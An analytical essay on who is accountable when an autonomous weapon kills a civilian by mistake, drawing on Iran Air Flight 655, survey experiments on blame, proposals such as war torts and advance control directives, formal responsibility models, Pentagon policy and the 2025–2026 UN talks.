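Eight days after the attack, President Reagan's administration offered the families compensation. It called the offer humanitarian and voluntary, and denied that it rested on "any legal liability or obligation" (Reagan Library, 1988).

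Iran first asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to condemn the attack, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) recounts, and then took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in February 1996. The agreement, published as the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, required the United States to pay $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims. An award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) records the same sums. The United States expressed "deep regret" in the agreement but did not admit that it had broken the law. American officials told The Spokesman-Review that the other $70 million settled banking claims, although Iran's news agency said that $30 million of the money was for the aircraft.

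The heirs of each wage earner were to receive $300,000 and the heirs of every other victim $150,000. These amounts add up to $61.8 million if 164 of the 248 victims earned wages. The payment for each victim depended on whether the victim had a job, not on how badly anyone aboard the Vincennes had behaved. The International Court of Justice removed the case from its list (*Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, 1996), so its judges never ruled on whether the United States was responsible.

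Flight 655 shows that a machine can perform as designed in a disaster without that settling who is accountable for the deaths. It also shows how little the law may offer victims even when people make every important choice. It cannot show that autonomy creates a gap in accountability, because a captain gave the order and investigators could check each crew member's account against the ship's recordings. The water truck case would be worse in one respect, because Crist could censure an officer for not looking at a display, but there might be no such officer if the drone's classifier misread the truck.

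### Does existing law suffice?

Criminal law would rarely hold the people behind an autonomous weapon responsible, and immunity and cost would defeat most lawsuits. Human Rights Watch believes gaps like these justify banning autonomous weapons. It says victims are entitled to a system that punishes those responsible, deters others and shows that justice has been done.

Heller thinks this holds autonomous weapons to a standard that human armies do not meet. When a reliable missile malfunctions, or a soldier honestly mistakes a civilian car for a tank, nobody has committed a war crime. In passages Bo quotes, he argues that a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because the weapons should misidentify fewer targets. Kuwali reports that others who think existing law can cope point out that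 people still design, program, activate and deploy the weapons, and that courts can examine those decisions.

Bo agrees that the law already leaves many civilian deaths without anyone to punish, but thinks Heller is too ready to accept this. She also doubts that anyone can make the comparison, because armies lack good statistics on human mistakes and people increasingly choose targets together with software. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how blame can disappear in an ordinary airstrike. The analyst thinks the commander pushed for an unrealistically low casualty estimate, the commander thinks he relied on good information, and each can believe the deaths were someone else's fault.

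Heller's comparison is convincing for the careful water truck case, since a soldier who made the same honest mistake would also go free, but it is less convincing for deliberate killing. A court can convict soldiers who shoot prisoners, but if a drone attacks people who are surrendering because its designers gave it no way to recognise surrender, the court may find that nobody intended the attack. An army that replaced its soldiers with such drones could leave more unlawful killings unpunished, even if it made fewer mistakes like the one in the water truck case.

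### Strikes that software has helped to choose

A court may be unable to convict anyone even when a human approved the strike. Bo discusses +972 Magazine's reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that the army describes as a database. One source told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man, before authorising a bombing. If that is accurate, an officer who approved a strike on a misidentified civilian could say he believed the man was a fighter because the system had marked him as one. That belief might be careless, but carelessness is not enough for a conviction under Article 30. When Bo wrote, around 2025, no one had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-assisted targeting.

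The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 raises a different problem, because investigators recovered the code that specified the drone's targets. That code might show what somebody wanted to attack, whereas the code in the water truck case would show that nobody wanted to attack a civilian vehicle. A court would then have to decide whether a petrol station in a city was a lawful target and how much harm to nearby residents the attackers expected. The fact that the software worked as designed could help the prosecution, even though the drone missed its target. But journalists and specialists cannot make a Russian commander or programmer testify. Russia's responsibility as a state would not depend on finding that person.

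### War torts

In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed holding states liable when no individual is guilty. States would have to pay for serious violations of the law of war, which she suggested treating as "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. According to Malik and colleagues, she uses state responsibility instead of individual responsibility to address the problem that a weapon cannot form a criminal intention.

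This first version might not help the driver's family, because a careful army could deny that it violated the law. In a 2022 article, *War Torts*, Crootof extended the idea to lawful acts that harm civilians. The family would then need to show that the strike killed the driver, but not that anyone was careless or broke a rule.

Liability of this kind would give the state a financial reason to buy better software, because an army whose verified drones killed fewer civilians by mistake would pay less compensation. Under *Koohi*, the army would owe nothing whether or not its software improved. A rich state might still treat compensation as a cost of fighting, and a scheme limited to autonomous weapons would give nothing to a family whose relative died through a soldier's honest mistake.

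Human Rights Watch considered a similar no-fault scheme, modelled on vaccine-injury compensation, and rejected it as a substitute for accountability. It doubted that many governments would agree to pay, or that autonomous weapons were valuable enough to justify such a scheme. Above all, it argued that compensation does not condemn anyone or recognise that the victim was wronged. This objection is much weaker when everyone was careful and nobody deserves condemnation.

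Punishment and compensation depend on different facts, as the table shows with four versions of the water truck case. In all four, the drone is American and the court follows *Koohi*.

| What happened | Could a court convict someone over the death? | Could the family win damages in an American court? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone took due care | No | No |
| The commander knew that the drone often struck civilian trucks | Perhaps, if the court accepts recklessness | No |
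| The manufacturer hid bad test results from the army | Perhaps, under national law | Unlikely, because the protection for combat would remain |
| The commander told the drone to attack civilian trucks | Yes | Unlikely, if he did it for a military purpose |

A conviction becomes more likely as the wrongdoing gets worse, but the family's chance of damages hardly changes. Crootof's 2022 proposal would require the state to pay compensation in all four versions, and prosecutors could still charge whoever was guilty.

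Compensation can also end a case without an explanation. In the 1996 settlement, Iran gave up all its claims over Flight 655 in return for the money. If the driver's government accepted similar terms, his family might be paid without ever learning who decided that a confidence score of 0.95 was high enough.

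## Whom do people blame, and does a more accurate machine change that?

Courts would seldom convict anyone over the water truck, but officers and ministers also risk public blame, which can end a career without a trial. Critics of autonomous weapons predict that commanders will escape public blame by blaming the machine. A defender might predict that people will stop asking who is accountable once the machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Researchers have begun to test such predictions with survey experiments, in which people read randomly assigned, slightly different versions of a story and then answer the same questions.

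### A war crime by a human or a machine

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) reports an experiment based on Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers. Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and analysed the answers of the 307 who were native speakers, passed an attention test and did not rush.

In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

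Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they divided the responsibility differently:

- *The pilot.* They held the machine less responsible than the human, by 0.89 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread). Even so, the machine's average rating was above the middle of the scale overall, though in Japan it was too close to the middle to tell.
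- *The general.* They held him more responsible when he had sent the machine, by 0.65 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random participant who read about the machine would rate him higher than a random participant who read about Woods about two times in three.
- *The two together.* The average of the pilot's and the general's ratings hardly differed between the versions.

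American and German participants clearly held the general responsible when he sent the machine, but not when he sent Woods, which counts against the prediction that a machine protects its commander from blame. Kneer and Christen conclude the opposite, that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command when a machine is involved, but their own results show that participants held the general more responsible. Participants did, however, hold the general less responsible for the machine's crime than they held Woods for his own.

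Although the average blame is the same in both versions, people receive less of it in the version with EMEX2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants gave Woods 6 and the general 4 in one version, and gave EMEX2 4.8 and the general 5.2 in the other. The average is 5 both times, but in the second version the general is the only person blamed, and the rest of the blame goes to a machine that cannot pay compensation or go to prison.

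Sparrow wrote that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible robot, but these participants did not. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a summary of research on life-and-death decisions, Malle and Scheutz (2021) also report that many people are willing to judge a machine's decisions morally and expect it to follow the same norms as a human. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may attribute malice or recklessness to machines, or may only treat them as if they had intentions, without really believing that they do.

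Earlier experiments on blaming machines had conflicting results. Kneer and Christen cite Shank and DeSanti, who took real cases in which AI broke moral norms and found that people judged it less harshly than humans. In several other studies they cite, people blamed machines as much as humans or more. They also cite Feier and colleagues, who found in 2022 that superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person. That finding seems to conflict with the general's higher rating, although people may think someone more responsible without wanting to punish him more.

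The main weakness here is that EMEX2 commits a deliberate crime, whereas the water truck drone made a mistake. Kneer and Christen also used only one story, and all three countries are rich democracies. "Morally responsible" could also mean blameworthy or answerable, so a participant who gave the general a 6 might have wanted him in prison or only wanted him to explain why he sent EMEX2.

### The person nearest the machine

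The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when an automated system fails, the blame lands on the nearest human operator, who had little control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and its makers.

Her evidence comes from case histories, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Such cases can show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is, because someone looking for it will naturally choose accidents that fit.

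Iran Air Flight 655 fits this pattern only in part. Blame first fell on the officer who had passed on a false report, but after the defense secretary had the censure withdrawn, no one on the ship was blamed.

Kneer and Christen's general also received more blame when he was the only human left in the story. But he had chosen to send the machine, so he may have deserved it. A better test of Elish's idea would use someone who could hardly have prevented the harm. Suppose a soldier had to watch twenty drones at once, with four seconds to stop each strike, and one drone hit the water truck. She would be a crumple zone if the public blamed her and ignored the planner who set the confidence limit at 0.95.

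In a 2016 article, Danaher gave a reason to expect this, which Kneer and Christen set out to test. He argued that when someone causes harm, people want to punish somebody. If nobody deserves punishment, there is a "retribution gap", and people may pick the wrong target. Kneer and Christen distinguish honest mistakes from manipulation. People might mistakenly blame a programmer who took every precaution, or excuse a careless one because the machine seems to be at fault. A manufacturer or an army might also protect itself by encouraging people to blame the machine.

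Danaher feared that people might lose trust in the law if their wish to punish went unsatisfied too often. Kneer and Christen think this is possible, but note that psychologists disagree about whether people punish mainly to make wrongdoers suffer or because punishment is useful to the group. If usefulness is the main reason, an explanation and a corrected classifier might satisfy more people than Danaher expected.

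### What a lower error rate changes

The prediction about accuracy has better evidence, although most of it concerns which weapon people would choose before a strike. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 American adults in June 2022. They described a UN-backed force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria that had found a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could attack with a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot would pick the target, or an autonomous one. Participants received different information about how often each type mistook civilians for insurgents, then chose between them.

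| What participants read about the risk of mistakes | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The risk was the same for both drones | about 13% |
| The risk was somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 61% |
| The risk was much higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 66% |

The researchers give the first figure, and the others follow from the changes in odds they report. The large jump is between the second and third rows, where a modest advantage in accuracy multiplied the odds of choosing the autonomous drone by about ten. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, and the difference between the first two could be as well, because it disappeared when the researchers left out people who had misremembered the risk.

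Many people already believe that autonomous drones are more likely to misidentify a target. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, participants who had read nothing about the risk put the chance of this at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the one with a human pilot. This belief only partly explains why people prefer the human pilot. Those who thought the risks roughly equal still tended to prefer him, and about a third of those told that he was much more likely to hit civilians chose him anyway.

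A 2026 follow-up, *Mind over Metal* by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, is consistent with the main finding. It reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from PRCP, the researchers' institute in Prague, says that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China. The summary gives no sample size or percentages, so it supports the direction of the American result but not its size.

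These findings also bear on Simpson and Müller's suggestion that the machine might have to be perfect if people feel deep and widespread horror at being killed by a robot. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked another 1,037 Americans to compare the two drones. Although 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing, 71 percent saw no difference in human dignity. In the main experiment, people who worried more about dignity were more likely to want a human pilot, but this link faded when the human pilot was less accurate. For these Americans, a fairly small gain in safety seems to outweigh the horror. However, they were choosing on behalf of villagers in Nigeria, who would have faced the danger but were not surveyed.

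### Do people stop wanting an answer?

Someone who would choose the more accurate drone may still want an explanation when it kills the wrong person. Similarly, passengers prefer airlines that rarely have crashes, but they expect a full investigation when one happens.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka came closest to testing this with a fifth version of their story. It gave both drones the same risk and added that officers in the chain of command had to minimise that risk and would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This addition had no significant effect on which drone participants chose. They repeated the comparison with a larger sample and again found no significant effect.

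Other results suggest that the public does care who answers for a killing. In the survey of 1,037 people, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous, and 55 percent thought the same about moral responsibility. People who expected these difficulties were neither more nor less likely than other respondents to choose the autonomous drone.

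The researchers suggest that participants may already have assumed that someone would be held accountable, in which case they learned nothing new from the extra sentence. The promise also covered only unlawful killings, and the strike on the water truck may not have been unlawful if everyone took due care. The promise would therefore have done little to reassure a participant worried about honest mistakes.

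How many people express concern about accountability depends a great deal on how researchers ask. When Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka let people explain their choice in their own words, only 8 of the 216 who had read nothing about risk mentioned responsibility. In a 2020 Ipsos poll they cite, about 53 percent of opponents of autonomous weapons agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. The two groups were different, but it is also much easier to agree with a listed worry than to think of it unprompted.

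A direct test would keep the death the same and vary the weapon's record. Some participants would read that the drone had wrongly struck one civilian truck in 100, and others one in 100,000. Both groups would then answer separately whether the commander should explain the strike, whether the army should pay the family and whether anyone deserved punishment. If people are consistent, the wish to punish should fall as the record improves, while the wish for an explanation might not change.

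Most existing studies of blame have varied something other than the weapon's accuracy. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) measured how much Americans blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians, but it varied how autonomous the system was. An earlier experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, described in PRCP's *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments*, did much the same. There is therefore little direct evidence that accuracy would end the demand for someone to be held accountable, although it clearly makes people more willing to use the weapon.

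### How much weight opinions can bear

Surveys became part of this debate partly because of the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners for a ban argue that public opposition shows that autonomous weapons are contrary to the clause. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter recalls her 2013 survey, in which most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed the weapons. Michael Horowitz then found that opposition weakened when people read that the weapons would be more useful than the alternatives.

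Carpenter objected that such results depend on what the researcher puts into the story and leaves out. Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, replied that most people know little about the subject and many have no settled opinion, so their answers will depend on context. Both points apply to the experiments on blame. A participant who has just heard of EMEX2 is giving a first impression, which might change after a real strike and weeks of news coverage.

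Soldiers' behaviour is harder to study than public opinion, and a soldier may not do what he says he would. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, from the Australian Army's research centre, describes realistic simulations in which participants decided whether to use lethal force with advice from software. The results suggest that people sometimes don't consider such advice at all, though researchers usually assume they will. An inquiry might therefore excuse an officer for trusting misleading advice that he had never considered. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators, but the study examined their own decisions and their sense of being in control, not whom they would blame.

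Despite these limits, the experiments help predict how deterrence will work. If the public blames a general more for sending a machine than for sending a pilot, he has a reason to ask for the machine's test results before sending it. If the public blames the soldier at the screen, the general has less reason to ask, and the soldier may refuse the job or stop every strike she is unsure about. An army that knows this can decide in advance who must explain a strike, rather than leaving it to whoever is nearest.

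The experiments cannot establish who is in fact responsible. If 90 percent of people blamed a tester who had done everything right, she would still have done nothing wrong, and a machine does not become a moral agent because people rate it 5 out of 7. Philosophers who think responsibility comes from the practice of holding people responsible might give public opinion more weight. But even they would probably want a practice that people still accepted after hearing the tester's side, which participants in these experiments never heard.

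## What besides better software would make someone answerable?

An army can decide before a patrol who will have to explain a wrongful strike, without changing the drone's code. Philosophers, computer scientists and diplomats have proposed new kinds of orders, records and oversight for this. Depending on the proposal, the water truck driver's family might get someone to blame, someone who must give reasons, or money. Most proposals provide only someone who must give reasons, and money would usually need a separate scheme such as Crootof's war torts.

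### Meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons demand "meaningful human control", a phrase that leaves open what counts as control and what makes it meaningful. In a 2018 article, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions:

- *Tracking.* The machine must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
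- *Tracing.* Its behaviour must trace back to at least one person who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The commander sent the drone to stop military supplies. That was no reason to attack a truck full of drinking water, so the drone failed to track his reasons in this strike. But if it left 999 of every 1,000 civilian trucks alone, it tracked his reasons most of the time, as a careful soldier does. Tracking would be harder if the truck had carried soldiers in the morning and water by noon, because a camera might not show the difference.

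Whether the strike can be traced to the commander depends on what he understood. It traces back to him if he had read the test report, knew the traffic and expected to account for mistakes. Tracing would fail if the tester knew the drone's error rate but had never heard of the road, while the commander knew the road but had seen only the manufacturer's brochure, because each would have had only half of the necessary knowledge.

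An army can make the commander answerable by letting only people trained on the test results launch the drone. He could then no longer plead ignorance if he took no precautions, though he would not be blameworthy if he took every precaution. Tracking depends more on the classifier and on where the army uses it, so it partly requires better software.

Neither condition requires a person at a screen. A soldier who watches twenty drones and has four seconds to stop each strike has no time to judge whether it fits anyone's reasons for attacking. A commander with no radio link to his weapon might have more control than she does, if he sent it to a road that only the enemy's army used.

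### Limits on targets, area and time

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS recommends limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to significantly change its mission without a person, for instance by learning as it flies. People should be able to switch it off in time, or it should be able to disable itself.

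On the busy highway described earlier, about 9 percent of the trucks the drone struck were civilian. If the commander allowed only two strikes per patrol, the drone would hit a civilian truck about once in five patrols. The limit would stop the drone from repeating a mistake many times before anyone noticed, though it would not make any single strike more accurate.

Someone would then have to decide whether to use the drone again. The first mistaken strike might be nobody's fault, but a commander who learned of it and immediately used the drone again would be careless. He can be blamed for this only if he finds out what the drone hit, and a drone that has no radio link and destroys itself in the attack provides no pictures. The army would need another way to check, such as a second drone that films the road.

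Limits also help investigators find the right person to question. If the drone struck a truck outside its permitted area, they would start with the people who built and tested the drone. If the truck was inside the area, they would ask the commander why he chose that area.

### Orders written in advance

A commander may have no time to make judgments once an autonomous weapon is in action. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt proposes that commanders make these judgments beforehand and record them in an "advance control directive". She takes the idea from medicine, where people record which treatments they want in case they later cannot decide for themselves. Her directive would cover weapons that act too fast for people to follow, large swarms, and slow missions, such as long undersea patrols, during which a human observer would lose concentration.

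Before signing, the commander would get to know the system in exercises and simulations. Engineers would slow down a fast weapon's decisions so that he could work through them one at a time, and speed up a slow weapon's. If he saw a drone confuse water tankers with fuel tankers, he could forbid it to attack either.

Arkin's responsibility advisor also recorded acceptance in advance, but from an operator about to start a mission. Devitt wants people with real authority to decide, with experts to consult and no time pressure. If the drone then killed the driver, investigators could compare the strike with the directive and ask the commander why he had written it that way.

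This would make him answerable, though not automatically blameworthy. Devitt accepts that a person is not morally responsible if others coerced him or he could not have foreseen the outcome. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to resolve the ethical and legal concerns about them.

The comparison with medicine is weak because a patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas the commander accepts them for drivers who have never heard of him. His directive does not replace their consent, so someone else should review it with their safety in mind. It could also go out of date. If he signed it in spring and the village well ran dry in summer, many more water trucks would use the road than he had planned for. An expiry date would force him to reconsider the directive.

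### Records that outsiders can read

Directives and test reports help the driver's family only if someone outside the unit can read them. According to the ICRC, the UN group's July 2026 draft required the operation of autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable. Even a complete log might be useless if nobody had time to read it. Devitt suggests that logs skip uneventful stretches and highlight changes and ambiguities. The drone's software gave its classification of the water truck a high confidence score, so the log should also highlight every use of force, whatever the score.

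Malik and colleagues want parliaments to receive some of this information. Their proposal concerns autonomous cyber weapons, but an army could adapt it for drones. Within 72 hours of authorising a deployment, the government would notify an oversight committee with access to secrets. The notice would confirm that the government had established who was deploying and commanding the system and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the targets and foreseeable side effects.

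The committee could privately question the officials who did the review and publish a finding with the secret parts removed. Malik and colleagues argue that it is easy to write a false report but hard to keep up a false story through several rounds of questioning. They admit that they know of no direct test of this in secret oversight, and that legislators tend to avoid such laborious scrutiny.

The law is a bigger obstacle. Malik and colleagues compared committees in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give committees access to secrets often exclude particular operations still under way.

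A 72-hour deadline would also come too late to influence a two-hour patrol, and an army that flew hundreds of patrols would send the committee more notices than it could review. It might work better to notify parliament before the first patrol of a given kind, and again after every civilian death. Ministers would then have to answer to people who could damage their careers. The driver's family would gain less, since they probably live in another country, but a published finding might at least tell them who had approved the patrols.

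### Can anyone check that someone is always responsible?

Besides good procedures, an army might want proof that, whatever went wrong, someone in its chain of command would be responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, study how hard this is to check. They count a person as responsible for a harm if she had a way to prevent it that would have worked whatever the others did.

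Suppose two officers, Reed and Shaw, each have a drone that will mistake the same water truck for a military one. If either launches, the driver dies. If they choose at the same moment, neither can be sure of saving him, because the other may launch. If Shaw chooses second and knows that Reed has held back, she can save the driver by holding back too.

| Reed | Shaw | Does the driver die? | Responsible if they choose together | Responsible if Shaw chooses second |
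|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | Launches | Yes | Nobody | Nobody |
| Launches | Holds back | Yes | Nobody | Nobody |
| Holds back | Launches | Yes | Nobody | Shaw |
| Holds back | Holds back | No | – | – |

Putting the choices in order therefore shrinks the gap. Jiang and Naumov compare this to give-way signs, which make clear who should have waited.

Reed caused the remaining gap. If he had held back, either the driver would have lived or Shaw would have been responsible for his death. Jiang and Naumov call this "second-order" responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. In their example, nobody reviewed a paper submitted to a conference. The reviewer is responsible if the organiser assigned the paper to one; otherwise, the organiser is responsible for leaving nobody to hold to account. An officer who forgot to appoint someone to count the traffic would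 be in the same position.

A third person can create a third-order gap, and so on, but Jiang and Naumov prove that this ends. If n people each act once, in order, knowing what the earlier ones did, and some combination of their choices would have prevented the harm, then someone is responsible at the nth order or below.

People can check the property, but this may take a lot of computing. They have to check whether, for every set of choices that leads to harm, someone had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Each higher order adds another layer of such questions, and Jiang and Naumov show that each layer makes the problem harder. Twelve yes-or-no decisions produce only 4,096 combinations, which a laptop can search quickly, but forty produce about a trillion.

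However, the definition has odd results. In the table's second row, only Reed launches and his drone kills the driver, yet he is not responsible at the first order because Shaw might have launched too. Jiang and Naumov mention other researchers who ask whether someone failed to take the most effective action to prevent the harm. By that test, Reed would probably be responsible.

In the original case the definition is too easy to satisfy. The commander could have prevented his drone from killing anyone by leaving it on the ground, so under it he is responsible however careful he was. Such a check would identify someone to question without showing that he was to blame. It also leaves out chance, even though the water truck driver died because of a classifier mistake that nobody chose.

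### The accountability horizon

Another formal result appears to show that sometimes no arrangement can work. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, consider groups of people and AI systems that influence one another, and set out four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome among them:

1. *Attributability.* Only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
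2. *Foreseeability Bound.* Nobody's share can be greater than the probability that she could have given the outcome, knowing what she knew and did.
3. *Non-Vacuity.* At least one member's share exceeds some minimum.
4. *Completeness.* The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies if people and machines form a loop. For example, a drone reports to its commander, the commander changes its orders, and the drone adapts to them. Each machine's autonomy score, between 0 and 1, is the share of its actions that come from its own policy multiplied by the share of its beliefs that its supervisors cannot infer.

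Suppose these shares are 0.9 and 0.8 for a drone, so that its score is 0.72. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can then foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. By the second axiom, the commander and the drone can each bear at most 0.28 of the responsibility. Together that makes 0.56, and the remaining 0.44 belongs to nobody, which breaks the fourth axiom. If the smallest loop has n members and the lowest score in it is Λ, the axioms conflict whenever

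n(1 − Λ) < 1, or equivalently Λ > 1 − 1/n.

The limit is 0.5 for two members and 0.9 for ten. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that above this limit, no audit or oversight board can restore full accountability unless someone reduces the machine's autonomy.

Real military command does not meet these axioms even when no machine is involved. A soldier might put one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spin the cylinder and fire at a prisoner. If the prisoner died, the second axiom would limit the soldier's share of responsibility to one-sixth. Nobody else caused the death, so five-sixths would belong to no one. A court martial would hold him fully responsible, because he had no right to take the risk. Tibebu and Shemtaga say a legitimate division always exists below their limit, but this assumes that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 1.

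Completeness also fails, because armies and courts may decide that nobody is to blame when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake, and they don't think this leaves any blame still to be assigned. Even attributability is doubtful, since the law of command responsibility can punish an officer for failing to have a past crime punished, even though he did nothing to cause the crime. Non-vacuity is the only one of the four conditions that armies clearly want.

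The argument about foresight also has a weak step. In their outline of the proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga reason that if a machine's beliefs are hard to know, its outcomes are hard to predict. But the commander on the busy highway could be more than 99.99 percent sure that his drone would hit some civilian truck without knowing anything about what the drone would "believe" on the way.

Even if the theorem is sound, it would not cover the water truck drone if that drone had no radio link. The drone and the commander would exchange nothing during the patrol, and Tibebu and Shemtaga treat such one-way arrangements as always governable. It would be strange to conclude that cutting the link made the driver's death easier to account for. Their computer experiments on 3,000 invented groups don't resolve this because, as they acknowledge, the experiments test only whether the model is consistent with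 itself.

Finally, the theorem divides responsibility into shares, some of which may go to machines, but answerability is not divided this way. The commander and the tester can each owe the family a full explanation of what they did, and neither owes less because the other owes one too. The same can be true of compensation, since courts sometimes make each of several defendants liable for the whole loss.

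### American policy and the AI companies

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. As Devitt quotes it, the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level and does not require a person to approve each strike, so a commander who chose the road, the hours and the class of target might have exercised enough judgment.

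Its testing rules are more specific. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, and test the weapon under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon should stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the Pentagon can waive these reviews in an emergency.

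These rules would produce signatures and test reports, so investigators would know which officials to question about the water truck. These records could also show that a tester had skipped a required trial, which would make her blameworthy. But the directive is an internal policy that gives the driver's family no right to see the reports or receive money.

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued mainly that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough, and said that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He also said that these weapons needed oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist, which is closer to a concern about accountability.

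OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, named human responsibility for the use of force as one of the company's principles, which is an argument from accountability. The contract terms OpenAI published were narrower. They cited the January 2023 directive and barred the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The protection depends largely on the Pentagon, because the directive does not require a person to approve each strike and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

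A company that objects to autonomous weapons only because they are unreliable could drop its objection once a model made fewer mistakes than trained soldiers. An objection based on responsibility would remain until someone had agreed to explain what the model did and knew enough to do so.

### What the UN draft asks of states

The GGE's December 2025 draft went further than the American directive on who is accountable. Under the draft, states "must ensure individual accountability", in part by operating autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and must have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. The draft recommended, but did not require, that a human assess the legal obligations and that users receive training and displays they can understand. It did not mention compensation.

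The chair told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). He said the agreed text kept a requirement of human control and judgement, along with measures on responsibility and accountability. In the last week of talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep the paragraph on a "responsible chain of command", under which a human could assess whether the law was being followed.

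The text became weaker over successive drafts. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft had already dropped a rule in earlier versions that limited these weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said he had deleted a paragraph because some states thought its wording sounded like a treaty. Austria said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The chair had also shortened a later paragraph so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. That paragraph probably contained the duty to investigate incidents, which came last in the December draft. If so, the change matters to the driver's family, because an investigation is how they would learn what had happened.

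The phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans would exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Another UN transcript records Turkey's statement that neither term set a new legal standard or required constant human control. On Turkey's reading, the wording would not add to what the commander already owed the driver's family.

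At present, a careful strike on the wrong truck may not breach any of a state's obligations. A binding treaty could change that by requiring states to keep records, appoint a responsible officer and investigate civilian deaths. A state that could not explain the strike would then have broken the law, even if the strike itself was lawful. The victims' government could make a claim without showing that anyone had been careless.

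### The outcome of 21 November 2026

States had to decide at a conference in Geneva in November whether to start negotiating such a treaty. Instead, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports. Under the new mandate, a group of experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

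Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the Guardian, says that more than 100 states favour a treaty and that Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

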